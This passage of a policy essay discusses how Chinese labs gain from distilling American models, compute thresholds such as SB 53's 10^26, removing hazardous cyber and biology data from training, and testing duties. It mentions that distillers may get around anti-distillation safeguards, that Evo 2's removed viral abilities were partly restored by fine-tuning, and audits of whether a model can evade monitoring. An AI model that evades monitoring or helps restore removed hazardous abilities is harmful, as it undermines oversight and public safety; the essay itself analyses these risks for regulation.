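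In April, the White House said in a memorandum that distilled models match the original only on selected benchmarks. In July, it hinted at sanctions and at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Soon, 235 companies, including OpenAI and Google, had backed a letter against restricting open models. The law on distillation is also unsettled, so companies object to it as a breach of their terms of service rather than as copyright infringement.

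Estimates of how much Chinese laboratories gain from distillation vary. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, starts from the top American laboratories having roughly 16 times more computing power than Chinese ones, according to ChinaTalk. IFP calculates from past trends that this should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, and estimates that distillation shortens that lead by 6.5 months.

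That result depends heavily on the 13-month estimate. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and everyone's computation grows fourfold, a 16-fold gap in computation would put a developer only 10 or 11 months behind. Since the actual lag is seven months, copying of every kind would then explain a difference of three or four months. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation helps models start to reason but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computation needed severalfold, though probably less than tenfold.

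Distilled models tend to be weaker at recalling facts, and a model far smaller than its teacher can't hold the same range of abilities. A developer that distills still needs its own reinforcement learning to make a model that reasons well in many settings. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that outsiders usually get only text, without the full set of probabilities that makes distillation inside a company so informative. These weaknesses are not universal. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gives the cyber abilities of the Chinese model GLM 5.1 as an exception to the White House's claim.

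Companies can make copying harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects some distillers to find ways around them. Epoch AI estimates that one of the three laboratories may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. A 90% cut would have left it 10 billion, still more than the 4 billion that were enough for R1's mathematics, while a 99% cut would have left 1 billion. Safeguards therefore have to block nearly all collection to protect a narrow skill, though blocking less may be enough to protect a broad range of skills.

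### Thresholds based on computation

If followers can copy data this easily, regulators might prefer to control computation, which is easier to measure. A compute threshold applies rules to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, sets that number at 10^26.

Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute, some of them much less. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish said these include models that advanced the frontier. He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25.

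If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the computation needed for a given ability falls tenfold in about 15 months. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would make up for that much progress, but regulators would have to lower it again as efficiency improved further. Some models are already below 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. It scored 148 on the general index, compared with 147 for Grok 4, which was released half a year earlier and took an estimated 5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Grok figure speculative and suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, but even a large error would leave a wide gap in computation between the two models.

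backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls Kaplan's disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters. One such plan would let everyone publish better algorithms, on the assumption that any cluster large enough to use them dangerously is under watch. A reply in the same discussion points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to exceed 10^26. It estimates that matching one of them, Fable 5.0, would still take about 10^26 operations with the newest methods. That is an outsider's guess, since Anthropic has not published figures for each model.

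Data-efficient training could make thresholds more or less effective, depending on how it works. The methods researchers have tested so far, such as repeating the same text, mostly use more computation. A developer who replaces missing data this way becomes easier to detect.

A new design might instead need far less of both. If a single gaming chip were enough, as Steven Byrnes guesses, no threshold of this kind would apply, because a chip doing 2 × 10^14 operations a second would take about 16,000 years to reach 10^26. Nobody has demonstrated such a design. Many of the improvements developers have found also work better at large scale (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*), so a small hidden project would gain less from them than a large laboratory does.

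Regulators could instead set limits on what a model has learned. Pachocki proposed shared limits based on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that these don't cover reinforcement learning. He argues that a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, and could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. He prefers to combine measures such as benchmarks of the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors stationed at the developer. These measures apply however a developer got its data, but they take more work than counting operations.

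### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Next Web's report on the release in October 2026, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four fifths of the improvement.

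The likely reason is that hacking draws heavily on general programming. A model that can read unfamiliar code, find bugs in it and test a fix has most of the skills needed to attack it. Moonshot would have had to remove much of the programming data to prevent this, and the model would have lost the skills that customers pay for.

Removing data should work better for knowledge that a model can't easily work out from other subjects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering out documents about hazardous biology and then training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The models lacked much of the hazardous knowledge and showed no loss of other abilities. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as models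 with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

Filtering thus increases the amount of data needed to misuse a model, because it removes the earlier knowledge that makes a small fine-tuning set sufficient. It does not stop the model from using information it receives later, and the filtered models could still use hazardous text in the prompt. The experiment also used small models by current standards, and a much larger one might reconstruct more of the missing information from the remaining text.

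The developers of Evo 2, a 2025 model trained on DNA sequences, left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Other researchers later restored part of the missing predictive ability by fine-tuning the published model on a small set of viral sequences. Filtering one model's training data gives little protection if the model is open and the missing data are few and public.

Some scientists therefore want to restrict access to the most dangerous data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a proposal in the journal Science, sorts biological data into five levels. Most data would stay open, while access to the most sensitive would require vetting and secure computers. Such rules can only work for data that are not yet public, such as new measurements of what makes a virus more transmissible. Few laboratories can produce these measurements, so they are much easier to control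 than web text. Ukraine's platform for battlefield images shows that outside developers can train on restricted data without taking copies, but nobody has yet tested whether restricting access to biological data in this way would slow a determined group.

### Who bears the cost of a duty to test

Governments could also require evidence that a system is safe before anyone uses it. A follower that copies a competitor's abilities saves on training data but still has to test its own model, so testing becomes a larger share of its costs.

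If the duty applied above a compute threshold, it would fall on the large laboratories, which can best afford it, but not on a firm that fine-tunes an open model to approve insurance claims. Applying the duty to particular uses would cover that firm, and the tests would resemble the real work more closely. But verifying that its system meets a strict limit on serious mistakes could cost the firm several times what it spent on training examples. Many small firms would have to buy a tested system or keep a person in charge of each decision.

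The developer of an open-weight model can test the model as published, as Moonshot can with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but can't test every version that others fine-tune after release. A government could make whoever adapts the model responsible for testing their version. That would work for a hospital or an insurer, which regulators can inspect, but hardly for an anonymous user with a dangerous purpose.

A testing duty may affect the leading laboratories mainly by delaying them. In a scenario ChinaTalk considers, American companies have to hold back new models for an extra six months. They would lose some revenue, but Chinese developers would also have to wait six months longer for new models to learn from, so the gap between them might hardly change. This forecast is based on the assumption that followers depend on released models for about half a year of progress. If the true figure is three or four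 months, the leaders would lose more of their advantage.
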